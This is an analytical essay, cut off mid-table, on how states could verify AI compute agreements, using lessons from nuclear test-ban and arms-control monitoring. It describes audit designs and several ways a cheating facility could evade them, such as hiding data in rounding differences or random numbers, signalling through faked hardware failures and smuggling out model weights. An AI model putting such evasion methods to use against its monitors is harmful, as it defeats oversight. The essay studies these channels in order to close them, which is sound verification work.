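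Suppose λ is 10 per cent, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The right-hand side is 5, so monitors have to detect at least 44 per cent of attempts. If satellites and spies detect only 20 per cent, the host has to let inspectors in. But if any access that raised detection above 30 per cent would also show a rival how to win a war, no level of monitoring would make a deal acceptable to both sides.

Coe and Vaynman also show that if monitoring revealed only whether states were complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A way to check AI chips that exposes nothing else would therefore be very valuable.

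The paper's historical cases fit its theory well. In the early 1930s, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen. The naval treaties of the period limited large warships without inspections, because spies could see battleships under construction. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

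These cases are good evidence of what officials feared, but weaker evidence that the fears were justified. When Soviet leaders reconsidered their military's objections to missile inspections in the mid-1980s, they concluded that the military was mainly hiding waste and incompetence. AI companies and defence ministries may also exaggerate how much others could learn from a log.

### Where AI data centres fall

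The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 military technologies on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and therefore how much else an inspector might see.

| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
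|---|---|---|
| Few other uses | Long-range missiles: agreements, with many ways to verify them | Nuclear fuel production: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| Many other uses | Warships, tanks, aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or on restricted inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, cyber weapons, recent drones: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone". The anti-satellite weapons talks of the late 1970s fell in this corner, and they failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so the Soviet Union wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the United States refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed to verify a ban could create "an unacceptable risk".

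Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to pose the same problem. The evidence of an AI system's purpose is deep in its code, and armies and companies will use similar systems for many purposes. They suggest that states restrict harmful actions instead of the technology, since others can observe the effects without access to anyone's code. But states could then respond only after the damage was done.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places AI data centres somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology in how hard they are to verify, because they are at least easy to see. But the difficulty depends on what an agreement limits. Inspectors can recognise and count chips, so a limit on their number is similar to a limit on warships. A limit on training runs is much harder to verify, because a forbidden run uses the same chips in the same hall as a permitted one, and inspection could expose secret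 work that an intelligence agency may be running on nearby machines.

The table describes what states achieved with the monitoring tools they had. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately leave improvements in those tools out of their theory, so the theory does not rule out a method that separates evidence of a violation from all other information.

### What harmless reports add up to

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, warns that better analysis alone will not solve the problem. Software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run is also better at collateral inference, which means using data supplied to show compliance to learn something else. In one of his examples, a series of summary reports reveals the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments.

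Suppose the facility with 10,000 chips reports one number a week, the percentage of its chip-hours that it spent on training:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (%) | 21 | 23 | 20 | 90 | 91 | 90 | 55 | 90 | 91 | 90 | 22 | 20 |

Each figure reveals little alone, but together they suggest that a large training run began in week 4, lost almost three days to some problem in week 7 and ended in week 10. Using the chips' top speed and a utilisation of 40 per cent, an analyst can estimate that the run used 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is useful evidence that it stayed below a limit of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If the developer releases a model in week 22, the analyst also learns that the developer takes about 12 weeks to release a model after training it, and can predict the next release three months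 ahead.

Old data can also become more revealing. Power readings seem to be among the safer records to share. But chips often draw less power while they exchange updates at the end of a training step, so readings taken every second might show that each step lasts 11 seconds. Suppose an engineer mentions in a talk three years later that each step processed 16 million tokens. A rival that kept the readings can now apply the rule of six operations per weight per token:

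weights = (10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 11 × utilisation) ÷ (6 × 16 million)

With utilisation between 35 and 45 per cent, the model had between 400 and 520 billion weights. The size of a three-year-old model may no longer matter much, but the rival can use the same method on newer readings. Daley therefore says a state must consider what a rival could learn from stored data with future tools as well as present ones.

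His answer is a requirement he calls filterability. Monitoring must separate the compliance signal from the secrets, and the monitored state must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, rather than rely on a promise that inspectors will ignore anything unrelated to compliance.

The weekly reports fail this test because they reveal much more than whether a run exceeded the limit, which is all that verifying the agreement requires. A single yes or no each quarter would be far better, provided the verifying state cannot keep changing the question. If it can ask whether the largest run exceeded 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, then ask about 0.8 or 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> depending on the answer, and so on, six answers would narrow a figure between 0 and 3.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to a range 0.05 × 10<sup>25</sup> wide.

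Daley cites research that reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but accepts that nobody has shown a whole monitoring system could do the same against a hostile state. No agreement can control what intelligence services deduce by combining the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers.

### Confidential inspections

Nuclear safeguards protect secrets by limiting who sees the data. Under its standard agreement, the International Atomic Energy Agency may not give other governments what its inspectors learn, with narrow exceptions such as reports to its Board of Governors.

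In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would place spies among nuclear inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but West Germany later accepted inspections. Vaynman and Volpe point out that inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's other forces, and that West German officials saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that they had no secret bomb programme.

According to Coe and Vaynman, a third party that reveals only whether a state is complying would in principle remove the trade-off. But both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep spies out. The United States reportedly penetrated UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq, so Iraq had some reason to fear the inspectors.

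An AI inspectorate would probably find it harder than a nuclear one to keep information confidential. Nuclear inspectors mostly deal with quantities of material, seals and samples, while an inspector who reads training code could memorise a valuable idea and take it home.

### A box that answers yes or no

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer, such as yes or no, so that no inspector sees the secret itself. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began designing one together in 2007. Inspectors would use it to check whether a sealed container held material from a warhead.

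*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes the first two prototypes. A detector measures gamma rays from the container, and an electronic unit checks whether they match the declared material. The unit shows a green light if they match and a red light if they don't, then deletes the measurements. Both prototypes worked in a 2009 exercise in which Norway played the nuclear power and Britain played the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the bomb's core.

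The next version measured real plutonium. The ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 helps show whether plutonium is weapons-grade, but the exact ratio may be secret, so the box reports only whether it exceeds a threshold. If the threshold were 10 to 1, samples at 12 to 1 and 20 to 1 would both produce a green light. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports tests on plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and, with an improved analysis, on internationally recognised standard samples in 2014. The box could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the British and Norwegian governments still described it as a research tool.

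One obstacle was that the two sides needed different assurances about the electronics. The host has to know that the box will not store or leak the measurement, and the inspectors have to know that it will not show green for a fake. Designing the box together helps, but either side could alter it later. Before a measurement, inspectors can ask the host to replace any module and then examine the original. Afterwards, they can examine every module except the one that processed the data, which is the one a cheat would most want to alter. That module is presumably off limits because it has handled the secret.

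The team wrote the software in two programming languages to see which version would be easier to authenticate. One language needed a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, while the other was already close to those instructions. In 2015 the two governments still described authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction, and guarding it afterwards, as elaborate and time-consuming.

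Secrecy also hampered Norwegian inspectors in a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Without plans of the building or details of the container, they could not tell whether the host could fool the detector, and they failed to develop a suitable inspection strategy.

In an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011, the monitoring team and the host disagreed over who should authenticate the equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*. The monitoring team did not expect to justify its tests to the host, but the host wanted an equal role because a badly handled test could make an honest state look like a violator. Each side found the other's behaviour suspicious, even though both were playing roles.

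The barrier also rules out independent analysis of the original data. If the light turns red and the host claims that the box is faulty, nobody can check the original measurement because it has been deleted, so the two sides can only measure again. A barrier for AI would have to perform a much harder task than comparing two isotopes, and both sides would have more code to check.

### Sharing less of the data

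States could still share raw data but make them less revealing, for example by releasing them late. In the earlier example, a training run at 40 per cent utilisation passes the limit on day 87 of 90. If the host released its records 65 days later, the maximum delay for missile tapes under START I, other states would see the violation on day 152, two months after training ended. Daley says late detection provides information but not a warning. A hash commitment can stop the host from editing the records in the meantime. Delay works well for secrets that expire, such as a release date, but not for training methods that stay valuable for years.

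Aggregation hides the details of individual runs, but those details may be what the agreement restricts. A quarterly total of 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations could come from one illegal run or ten legal ones.

Coarser sensors worked well under Open Skies, where the tanks were much larger than the features the host wanted to hide. In a data centre, the detail needed as evidence can be the same detail the host wants to hide. Daily averages of power use would conceal the 11-second steps, but analysts may need that pattern to distinguish training from answering users' questions.

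Restricting who receives the data reduces the risk of leaks, but it also leaves fewer analysts to notice a hidden training run. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would still have to convince the other that it was complying, and the other is the government it least wants to share its data with.

All four measures leave some doubt about compliance. Daley expects opponents of an agreement to exploit that doubt by demanding more access, which would increase the fear of espionage and lead the monitored state to restrict its data further. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year for a complete test ban, while the Soviet Union offered three. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

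He recommends that independent teams test in advance what each monitoring method can detect and what it leaks, so that demands for more access have to be based on evidence. Seismologists did similar work for the test ban over two decades, a pace he considers far too slow for AI.

Governments have sometimes escaped this cycle by asking for less. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would identify banned missiles leaving the factory without revealing technical details of permitted ones. American officials knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but judged that the arrangement would reveal enough. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

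## Analysis by each side's own computer inside the facility

In-facility analysis keeps the secret record inside the building, whereas an information barrier would delete it. Each state installs its own computer next to the data centre, both computers examine the same records, and only a result that both produce leaves the building.

The most detailed plan is *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the working draft that also calls for evidence of every calculation a model makes. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, published it to attract corrections. Nobody has built the whole system. The design is also called "Glass Perimeter", after the optical fibre that separates one side's electronics from the other's.

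### The path of one customer's question

Suppose the facility with 10,000 chips now answers customers' questions, under an agreement that allows only approved models and bans their use for fraud. A customer asks for help with a letter to a landlord.

1. Capture. The verifying state's network tap copies everything that passes through the cable, including the question and the answer. It can't tell where either begins, so it simply turns each batch of traffic into a hash commitment.
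2. Commitment. Only the hashes leave the facility. Both states store them and note when they arrived. The monitored state also calculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to check that the tap sent nothing else.
3. Storage. The monitored state keeps the traffic itself, known as the plaintext, and writes a manifest of what each stretch contains.
4. Challenge. Weeks later, the verifying state picks some hashes at random, and one of them covers the letter. It sends its choice over a one-way link to an audit room inside the facility.
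5. Checking. The monitored state supplies the plaintext, the model and its settings. Each state's computer confirms that the plaintext matches the hash, then pieces the question and answer together.
6. Re-execution. Each computer puts the question to the declared model again to see whether it gives the recorded answer, and looks for signs of fraud.
7. Release. If the computers agree, both states receive a short message, which by default contains little more than the challenged hashes. If they found a violation, the message can point to the hashes of the suspicious records.

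The monitored state commits to its records before it knows which ones the other side will challenge, so it can't alter only those. If it doesn't produce a matching record, it fails the challenge outright. A re-execution that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the state may have run another model, logged a setting wrongly or had a faulty chip. If the computers' results differ, nothing leaves the room and the governments have to investigate. A government could rig its computer to cause a mismatch deliberately, which would send it one bit of information, so the draft calls for an agreed limit on such failures.

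Capturing the traffic is cheap if the taps go only on the cables between the data centre and the outside world. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, calculates that 256 chips answering questions produce about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token travels in about 250 bytes of packaging, for a total of 96 megabytes a second. At that rate the whole facility would send out about 325 terabytes a day, compared with the 11 million terabytes that could move between its servers. He estimates that these taps would cost under 0.01 per cent of what the data centre costs. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of similar devices to record trading traffic.

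### Glass instead of trusted chips

The tap belongs to a rival government and reads every customer's question. The monitored state could not make it safe by inspecting its chips, because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any components. The design in *A system overview* therefore relies on optical splitters instead of any chip that both governments would have to trust.

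The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together so light entering one leaves through both. It has no electronics, and an inspector can check it with a microscope. A splitter on the tap's outgoing cable gives the monitored state an exact copy of every hash.

The tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light. The monitored state's own equipment therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and then into new light before sending it on. That equipment could also alter the hashes, so a second splitter lets the verifying state compare the equipment's output with what its tap sent. Each side has to trust only its own electronics and the glass.

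Hidden messages can also travel the other way. A state that had secretly trained a model would want to get it out of the monitored facility. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that a sender could hide information in the random numbers that ordinary internet traffic contains, much as a signing device could have hidden a silo's number. Their proposed gateway would overwrite these numbers with ones that both states generate. Each state commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither state can control the result. If they choose 1011 and 0110, the gateway writes 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101.

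The gateway has been designed and simulated but not built. In simulation it handled 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100,000. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device, and acknowledge that the design still needs real tests.

In the audit room, the computers that each government trusts would probably be too simple to run a large model, so the draft has them supervise faster, untrusted chips. The trusted computer gives a fast chip the model and the question but not the recorded answer, so a sabotaged chip can't repeat it. The draft recommends at least three such setups, one for each side and one for a third party, built from different hardware and software so that a single flaw doesn't affect them all.

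Security in this room has to be much stricter than in the rest of the facility, because the verifying state's computer handles model weights and customers' data there. A leak of even a few bits could matter. But the room might hold only three racks of servers, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

### What 300 clean audits prove

Suppose a share p of all requests breaks the agreement. One random audit misses the violations with probability 1 − p, and n audits all miss them with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the largest share that could plausibly escape, set that probability to 5 per cent:

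(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 audits that find nothing, the verifying state can be 95 per cent confident that violations make up less than 1 per cent of requests. The formula does not include the total number of requests, so 300 audits are as informative for a large data centre as for a small one.

This calculation assumes that auditing a violation always reveals it. Re-execution can show that an approved model wrote a letter, but deciding whether the letter is part of a fraud takes judgement, which the draft would leave to AI inspectors. If they recognise a violation only half the time, the chance that a single audit catches one falls to p/2, and the bound doubles to 6/n.

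| Audits that found nothing | Upper bound if audits recognise every violation | Upper bound if they recognise half | Violations this could still hide in 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 200,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 2,000 |

The last column assumes the lower recognition rate. Even 2,000 requests could be enough to plan a serious cyberattack, so the percentage is much more reassuring for a rule about most of a facility's work, such as which model it runs, than for a ban on rare but dangerous uses. If the inspectors can't recognise a certain kind of violation at all, more audits won't help them find it.

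The period the audits cover also matters. If the verifying state spreads 300 audits over a year, the facility could do only forbidden work for three and a half days and still keep that work to 1 per cent of the traffic. With 300 audits every day, the 1 per cent bound applies to each day.

According to the draft, a monitored state that cheats would have to avoid detection every time, because the verifying state needs to catch it only once. Cheating would not be worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeded the expected gain. But commenters on the draft objected that this works only if an alarm reliably indicates cheating.

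If the inspectors wrongly flagged one innocent request in 1,000, they would raise about three false alarms in 3,000 audits a day. If 0.1 per cent of requests broke the rules and the inspectors recognised half of them, they would also raise one or two genuine alarms. Nobody could tell from a single day's alarms whether any requests had broken the rules. Over a month the excess would show, but only if the verifying state knew the normal rate of false alarms. The draft says that the system needs testing to establish this rate, and that both states must agree in advance how to investigate an alarm. It does not propose a procedure for these investigations, which is probably its most serious gap.

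### Compared with a national data centre

An analyst at a test-ban national data centre can keep a seismic recording for decades, compare it with classified satellite images and discuss it with allied experts. In the audit room, a government's computer processes much more sensitive records, but they can't leave the room, and the government keeps only a hash and an agreed result.

That would make it harder for the verifying state to convince other governments of a violation, because they could not examine the record unless the monitored state released it. A third party's computer in the room would help if those governments trusted the third party.

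The verifying state would also have trouble using its own intelligence. *A system overview* proposes sending every input to all the computers in the room, so a program that searched for names supplied by a spy would reveal those names to the host. The verifying state could still use intelligence to choose which records to check. If a source reported an AI-driven attack between two and four o'clock on 3 March, it could challenge the hashes from those hours. The host would see which records it had to fetch, so the verifying state would need to mix these challenges with enough random ones to protect its source.

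Keeping the plaintext lets the two states re-examine it later with better tools. If researchers discover in 2029 how to recognise a type of fraud that inspectors missed in 2027, the verifying state can challenge the 2027 hashes again and run the new software on the original records. A cheat would therefore have to fool future inspectors as well as present ones, which is an advantage over an information barrier.

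The advantage lasts only as long as the monitored state keeps the records. Cankaya thinks the state could afford to store customers' traffic indefinitely, although privacy law might not allow this everywhere. A state that left the agreement could delete everything. When Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting in 2019, other governments kept the data already sent to Vienna. In this design, the verifying state would have only hashes, from which it couldn't recover a deleted record.

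### Matching the answer to the last digit

The audit is much stronger if re-execution gives exactly the same result as the original run. If rounding errors force auditors to accept near matches, the monitored state can hide information in the small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even with the best statistical checks, it could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. In the worst case, a fleet of 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

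Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these errors are mostly predictable, although many engineers regard them as unavoidable noise. He ran the same prompts repeatedly through unmodified software and kept the same chip type, software versions, number format, division of the model among chips and number of requests processed together. The results were identical except for some models in compressed number formats, where the chips added partial results in whatever order they finished. Of the conditions he kept the same, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and the operator can log it for each step.

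He also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia chips on ordinary processors, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values he compared for one of the model's two main types of component, and made no errors for the other type on any of four types of Nvidia chip. This is a strong result because the auditors would not need the monitored state's chips. But the program does not yet handle the mixture-of-experts designs that most leading models use, in which each token passes through only some parts of the model, and he has tested it only against Nvidia hardware.

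Auditing would need relatively little computing. Cankaya considers 3,200 audits a day, enough for a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one violation if 0.1 per cent of records are false. For answers of typical length from a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, about three server processors could do the basic arithmetic. Imitating the rounding as well would raise this to at least 30 or so.

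Others have reached similar results by restricting the software. *EigenAI* (2026) reports identical results from repeated runs on current chips, with a negligible loss of speed. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences by using whole numbers, and gets identical results from ordinary processors and AI chips. However, it compares its speed only with its own slow version, so it does not show whether the method is fast enough for a commercial service.

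Amodo's pilot runs on Nvidia's H200 chips and uses a statistical test called DiFR, which checks whether an answer is close enough to what the declared model would have produced. The firm's announcement gives no detection rates.

### Why training is harder to audit

One reader of *A system overview* argued that exact re-execution would require all software in a data centre to stay repeatable through every update. Cankaya replied that most software for answering questions is already repeatable. The reader accepted this but maintained the objection for training, where software more often adds results in an unpredictable order. Developers can use repeatable alternatives, and Cankaya says leading laboratories already prefer them because they make training more stable, but his own tests did not cover training.

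An answer to a customer is also a small, self-contained calculation, while each training step starts from the result of the step before. Auditors therefore need a checkpoint from just before a training step to repeat it. The 90-day run in the earlier example had about 706,000 steps of 11 seconds each. If the developer saved the model every 10 steps, it would have to store about 56,000 terabytes of weights. An audit room with 100 chips would need about three hours to repeat one 10-step stretch and 38 days to repeat 300 of them. Saving the model every 1,000 steps would cut the storage to about 560 terabytes, but repeating one stretch would then take nearly 13 days.

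Several recent methods try to ease this trade-off. *SciCheck* (2026), which scientists could use to check each other's models, commits to each stretch of training with a hash and then selects some stretches at random. After each pass through the training data, the developer can delete the stretches that weren't selected. This helps less with large language models, which often train on most of their data only once. *Training Witnesses* (2026) would record a compact entry for every step and check each step with a set probability. It also limits the training program's complexity so that a developer can't hide information in the code instead of declaring it as data.

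*SciCheck* accepts a repeated stretch of training if the final weights differ from the recorded ones by only a small fraction of how far the weights moved. *OVIG* (2026), designed for customers who pay someone else to train a model, also allows a margin of error, based on experience with honest runs. Such margins are reasonable between scientists or business partners, but a hostile government could look for useful changes small enough to fit within them.

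Monitoring training would also require taps inside the data centre. According to Cankaya, these might add 0.2 to 1.5 per cent to its cost, even if they recorded only random samples. They would not cover the copper cables that connect chips within a rack, because signals in copper, unlike light in glass fibre, can't be split passively. Google links more than 9,000 of its chips into a single unit, so an entire training run could take place within one unit without sending data through a tap between units.

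In reply to a reader, Cankaya suggested starting by verifying how models are used and auditing finished models, until the methods for verifying training are ready. This seems sensible, but an agreement that limited training compute would have to rely on other evidence in the meantime.

### Ways around the taps

The design assumes that everything entering or leaving the monitored chips passes through a tap. But a facility could also send signals by radio or through its power lines. *A system overview* proposes shielding, filters and jamming to keep hidden channels below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years.

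A much smaller secret could still get through. Cankaya and colleagues describe an operator that fakes hardware failures and encodes a message in the point where each answer breaks off. A fleet of 200,000 chips would normally have about 96 failures a day, and each could carry up to 13 binary digits. The total of about 1,250 digits a day is far too small to move a model but enough for a password or the name of a target. The gateway also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, because customers can type whatever they like.

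A separate check could reveal whether the chips' memory holds a hidden program. The verifying state fills the memory with random data, then asks for parts of it at unpredictable moments. If a hidden program occupied some of the memory, the facility would have to fetch the missing data from elsewhere and would reply too late. Filling a group of chips this way takes tens of minutes, or hours if the check includes their disks, so it interrupts normal work. Nobody has yet shown that such a test can tell one server's memory from another's over a network.

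None of this helps if the state has a data centre that the others don't know about. Cankaya agreed with a reader who raised this problem, but considers it more political than technical.

### Zero-knowledge proofs as a substitute

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The monitored state could use one to prove that an approved model produced a certain answer, without showing anyone the model or the answer. The verifying state would not need a computer in the building, which would remove the greatest risk of leaks. *A system overview* treats these proofs as a backup, mainly because they take so much computing power.

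The draft cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights on 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the 3/n rule would put the rate of violations below 0.03 per cent. Those 100 chips would be one in every 2,000 in a fleet of 200,000. According to the draft, each proof would take ten times as long for a model 100 times larger, if the trend seen in smaller models continues.

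Random sampling therefore makes proofs about answers more practical than their speed suggests. Training is much more demanding. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites researcher Yonadav Shavit's view that such proofs are too inefficient to check training at this scale, and rates proofs of training in general as needing more research.

The proofs also work with whole numbers, while AI chips round as they calculate. To match a chip's answer exactly, the proof would have to include the chip's rounding, and nobody knows how much that would slow the proof. Most current proof systems require the monitored state to publish the model's architecture, which developers often keep secret.

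Relying on proofs would also limit what the verifying state can ask. In the audit room, that state could run new software on old records and follow up on anything suspicious. With proofs alone, it would need the monitored state to produce a new proof for each new question.

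## Which states can analyse the data themselves

Every state that has signed the nuclear test ban treaty has a right to the same raw data, but a government without analysts can do little with it. The treaty has 188 signatories (CTBTO, 2026). In August 2025, when it had 187, about 2,000 people in 153 states had accounts with access to the data, and the other 34 states had no access, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Some states with access made little use of the data.

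The traffic figures also suggest that a few national data centres (NDCs) take nearly all the data and many take little more than the bulletins. CTBTO distributes about 14 terabytes of data and products a year, or about 250 megabytes a day for each of the 153 states. A seismometer that measures movement in three directions 40 times a second produces about 40 megabytes a day before compression. The average state therefore receives about as much as six such instruments produce, or perhaps 15 with compression, while the network has 170 seismic stations. Use is growing, though. CTBTO reports that downloads through one streaming service tripled between 2024 and the end of 2025, to 1.8 terabytes a month.

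Nearly 100 experts from more than 60 countries attended an NDC workshop in Beijing in October 2024, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *2024 National Data Center Workshop Opens in Beijing* (2024). Experts from 25 NDCs have tested a new program for analysts that the United States supplied. These are rough indicators, since attendance also depends on travel budgets, but they suggest only a few dozen states can do serious analysis of their own.

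### What Vienna supplies

CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* describes a programme that the test-ban organisation launched in 2022 to narrow this gap. The programme helps governments designate a national data centre (NDC), open secure accounts and train staff. The poorest countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states can also get a "capacity building system", which is equipment for receiving and processing the data. By the end of 2025, 13 states had opened or reactivated accounts, 17 had set up or revived an NDC, and 19 had received equipment. Some had let an earlier account or centre lapse, so keeping a centre running is a problem as well as setting one up.

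About 560 people attended CTBTO's 24 training events in 2025. Its *Intensive Training for National Data Centre Analysts* describes a four-week course in 2013 with nine trainees, one of them from Solomon Islands. The organisation installed a capacity building system there in 2025, twelve years later, and the trainee could easily have moved to another job by then.

The free software package NDC-in-a-Box covers most of an analyst's work. Analysts use Geotool to mark when each wave arrived at each station and to locate the event. Another program compares the signals at neighbouring infrasound sensors to find the direction a sound came from. A third, iNSPIRE, identifies radioactive atoms from the energy of their radiation, and the IDC's own analysts use the same version. The organisation also provides WEB-GRAPE, which traces the air at a station back to its possible origins.

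### Practising on a forged explosion

Germany's National Data Centre (NDC) has organised exercises since 2007 in which national centres investigate a possible violation. *The National Data Centres Preparedness Exercises (NPE)* (Gestermann, Bönnemann and Ceranna, 2011) traces the idea to a 2006 workshop in Kyiv. NDC staff wanted an independent test of their own procedures and of the International Data Centre's products. The early exercises used only seismic data, but later ones added infrasound, simulated radioactive releases and fictional governments with reasons to lie.

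*Scenario design and analysis tasks of the National Data Centre Preparedness Exercise* (Ross, Gesternann and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2019 exercise, in which the fictional state of Raetia announced a reactor accident. The national data centres had to decide whether radioactive material detected at the treaty's stations was consistent with such an accident, and whether a seismic event had occurred in the region the material came from. In the scenario, Raetia had in fact released particles deliberately to draw attention away from xenon leaking from a nuclear explosion.

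The 2024 exercise reversed the roles by having the accusing state forge its data. Ross, Steinberg and colleagues, in *The challenging multi-technology scenario of the NPE 2024*, describe how the fictional state of Andlantis asked other centres to help it interpret recordings from its own seismometers. It later released infrasound and xenon measurements as well, and all the data suggested that its neighbour, Bezores, had tested a nuclear weapon. The scenario was based on a real earthquake near the island of Terceira in the Azores in January 2024.

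Austria's NDC worked through the case with an analyst from Mongolia's NDC as part of a mentoring programme. Mitterbauer and Ulziisaikhan, in *Participation of the Austrian and the Mongolian NDCs to the CTBTO Mentoring*, report what gave the forgery away:

- Andlantis supplied one seismic reading every two seconds, which can capture vibrations no faster than one cycle every four seconds. Public stations near Terceira had recorded vibrations of up to 20 cycles a second, with the clear pattern of an earthquake.
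- One infrasound recording matched the trace of North Korea's 2013 test at a treaty station. The analysts established this with help from the Dutch NDC.
- The xenon measurements fitted an explosion only if someone confused the number of atoms that fission produces with the rate at which those atoms decay.

The organisers meant the forged xenon to look like a delayed leak from an explosion, so the analysts may have been stricter than the scenario required. They still concluded correctly that no nuclear explosion had taken place. This is encouraging evidence that shared data can expose a false accusation, but it comes from one experienced centre and its trainee, who had months and knew that it was an exercise. A newly equipped NDC in a real crisis would have none of these advantages.

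### How Belgium divides the work

Even a rich country may choose not to analyse everything. Belgium's National Data Centre concentrates on radioactivity and works with the Netherlands and Luxembourg on the seismic, infrasound and underwater data, according to its *Summary of activities in 2023*. That year it reviewed 463 measurements of airborne particles, about nine a week, and found no clear sign of a nuclear explosion. It also picked out six unusual xenon samples, which most likely came from civilian sources. It looked more closely at three cases, including a small amount of radioactive iodine at St Helena.

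The IDC had flagged the detections in those 463 measurements. If each of the treaty's 73 particle stations supplies one sample a day, the network produces about 26,600 a year, so the Belgian centre reviewed fewer than 2 per cent of them. This is a sensible use of a small staff, and the centre does judge for itself whether a flagged detection matters. But reviewing flagged samples is a poor way to find detections that the IDC's software has missed.

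The Benelux arrangement lets Belgium put its effort into difficult problems, such as working out where a radioactive cloud began. FREAR, a program the Belgian centre uses in this research, also helped the Austrian and Mongolian analysts in the 2024 exercise. In return, Belgium gives up some independence. If the shared seismic analysis is wrong, all three governments may repeat the mistake, and anyone who counts their statements as three separate opinions will be too confident.

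This is a small risk for Belgium, because the three countries are close allies and Belgium keeps its own access to the raw data. It could hire a seismologist if it began to doubt the shared results. A state that pooled its analysis with a government it distrusted, or that gave up its own access, would take a much larger risk.

### Evidence that others cannot check

A few governments can also add evidence from national technical means. The United States, for example, has satellites, spies and intercepted messages as well as the seismograms that everyone receives. In the 2024 exercise, Andlantis shared its recordings, which let other centres find the forgery. Governments rarely share intelligence this way, because it could reveal how they obtained it.

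Suppose the treaty data lead every government to put the chance of a nuclear test at 20 per cent, which is the same as odds of 0.25. One government also has an intercepted message that is nine times as likely if there was a test:

0.25 × 9 = 2.25, or a probability of 69 per cent

It announces that it has secret proof. A second government thinks there is an even chance that the accuser would say this regardless of the truth. Otherwise, it expects the accuser to make the claim 90 per cent of the time after a real test and 10 per cent of the time when there was none. Averaging the two possibilities, it puts the chance of hearing the claim at 95 per cent after a test and 55 per cent without one:

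0.25 × (0.95 ÷ 0.55) = 0.43, or a probability of 30 per cent

Both governments have read the seismograms correctly and reasoned sensibly, yet one thinks a test probably happened and the other thinks it probably didn't. Better training at the second government's NDC would not resolve the disagreement. Governments without their own intelligence sources faced this problem when the United States claimed that China had carried out a secret test in June 2020.

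The same inequality would affect an AI agreement. A state with good satellites and informants inside laboratories could suspect an undeclared data centre that other members could not find. It would also know which shared records to examine more closely.

### What re-analysis of AI data would take

Suppose an AI agreement covers 20 facilities like the one with 10,000 chips, and each facility completes one 90-day training run a year. The figures below extend the earlier examples. The staff numbers are guesses because nobody has run such a centre.

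| Task for a national centre | Computing | Staff | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check chip inventories and power readings | A few ordinary servers for about 70 GB a day | 5 to 10 analysts | Knowing how efficiently the chips work |
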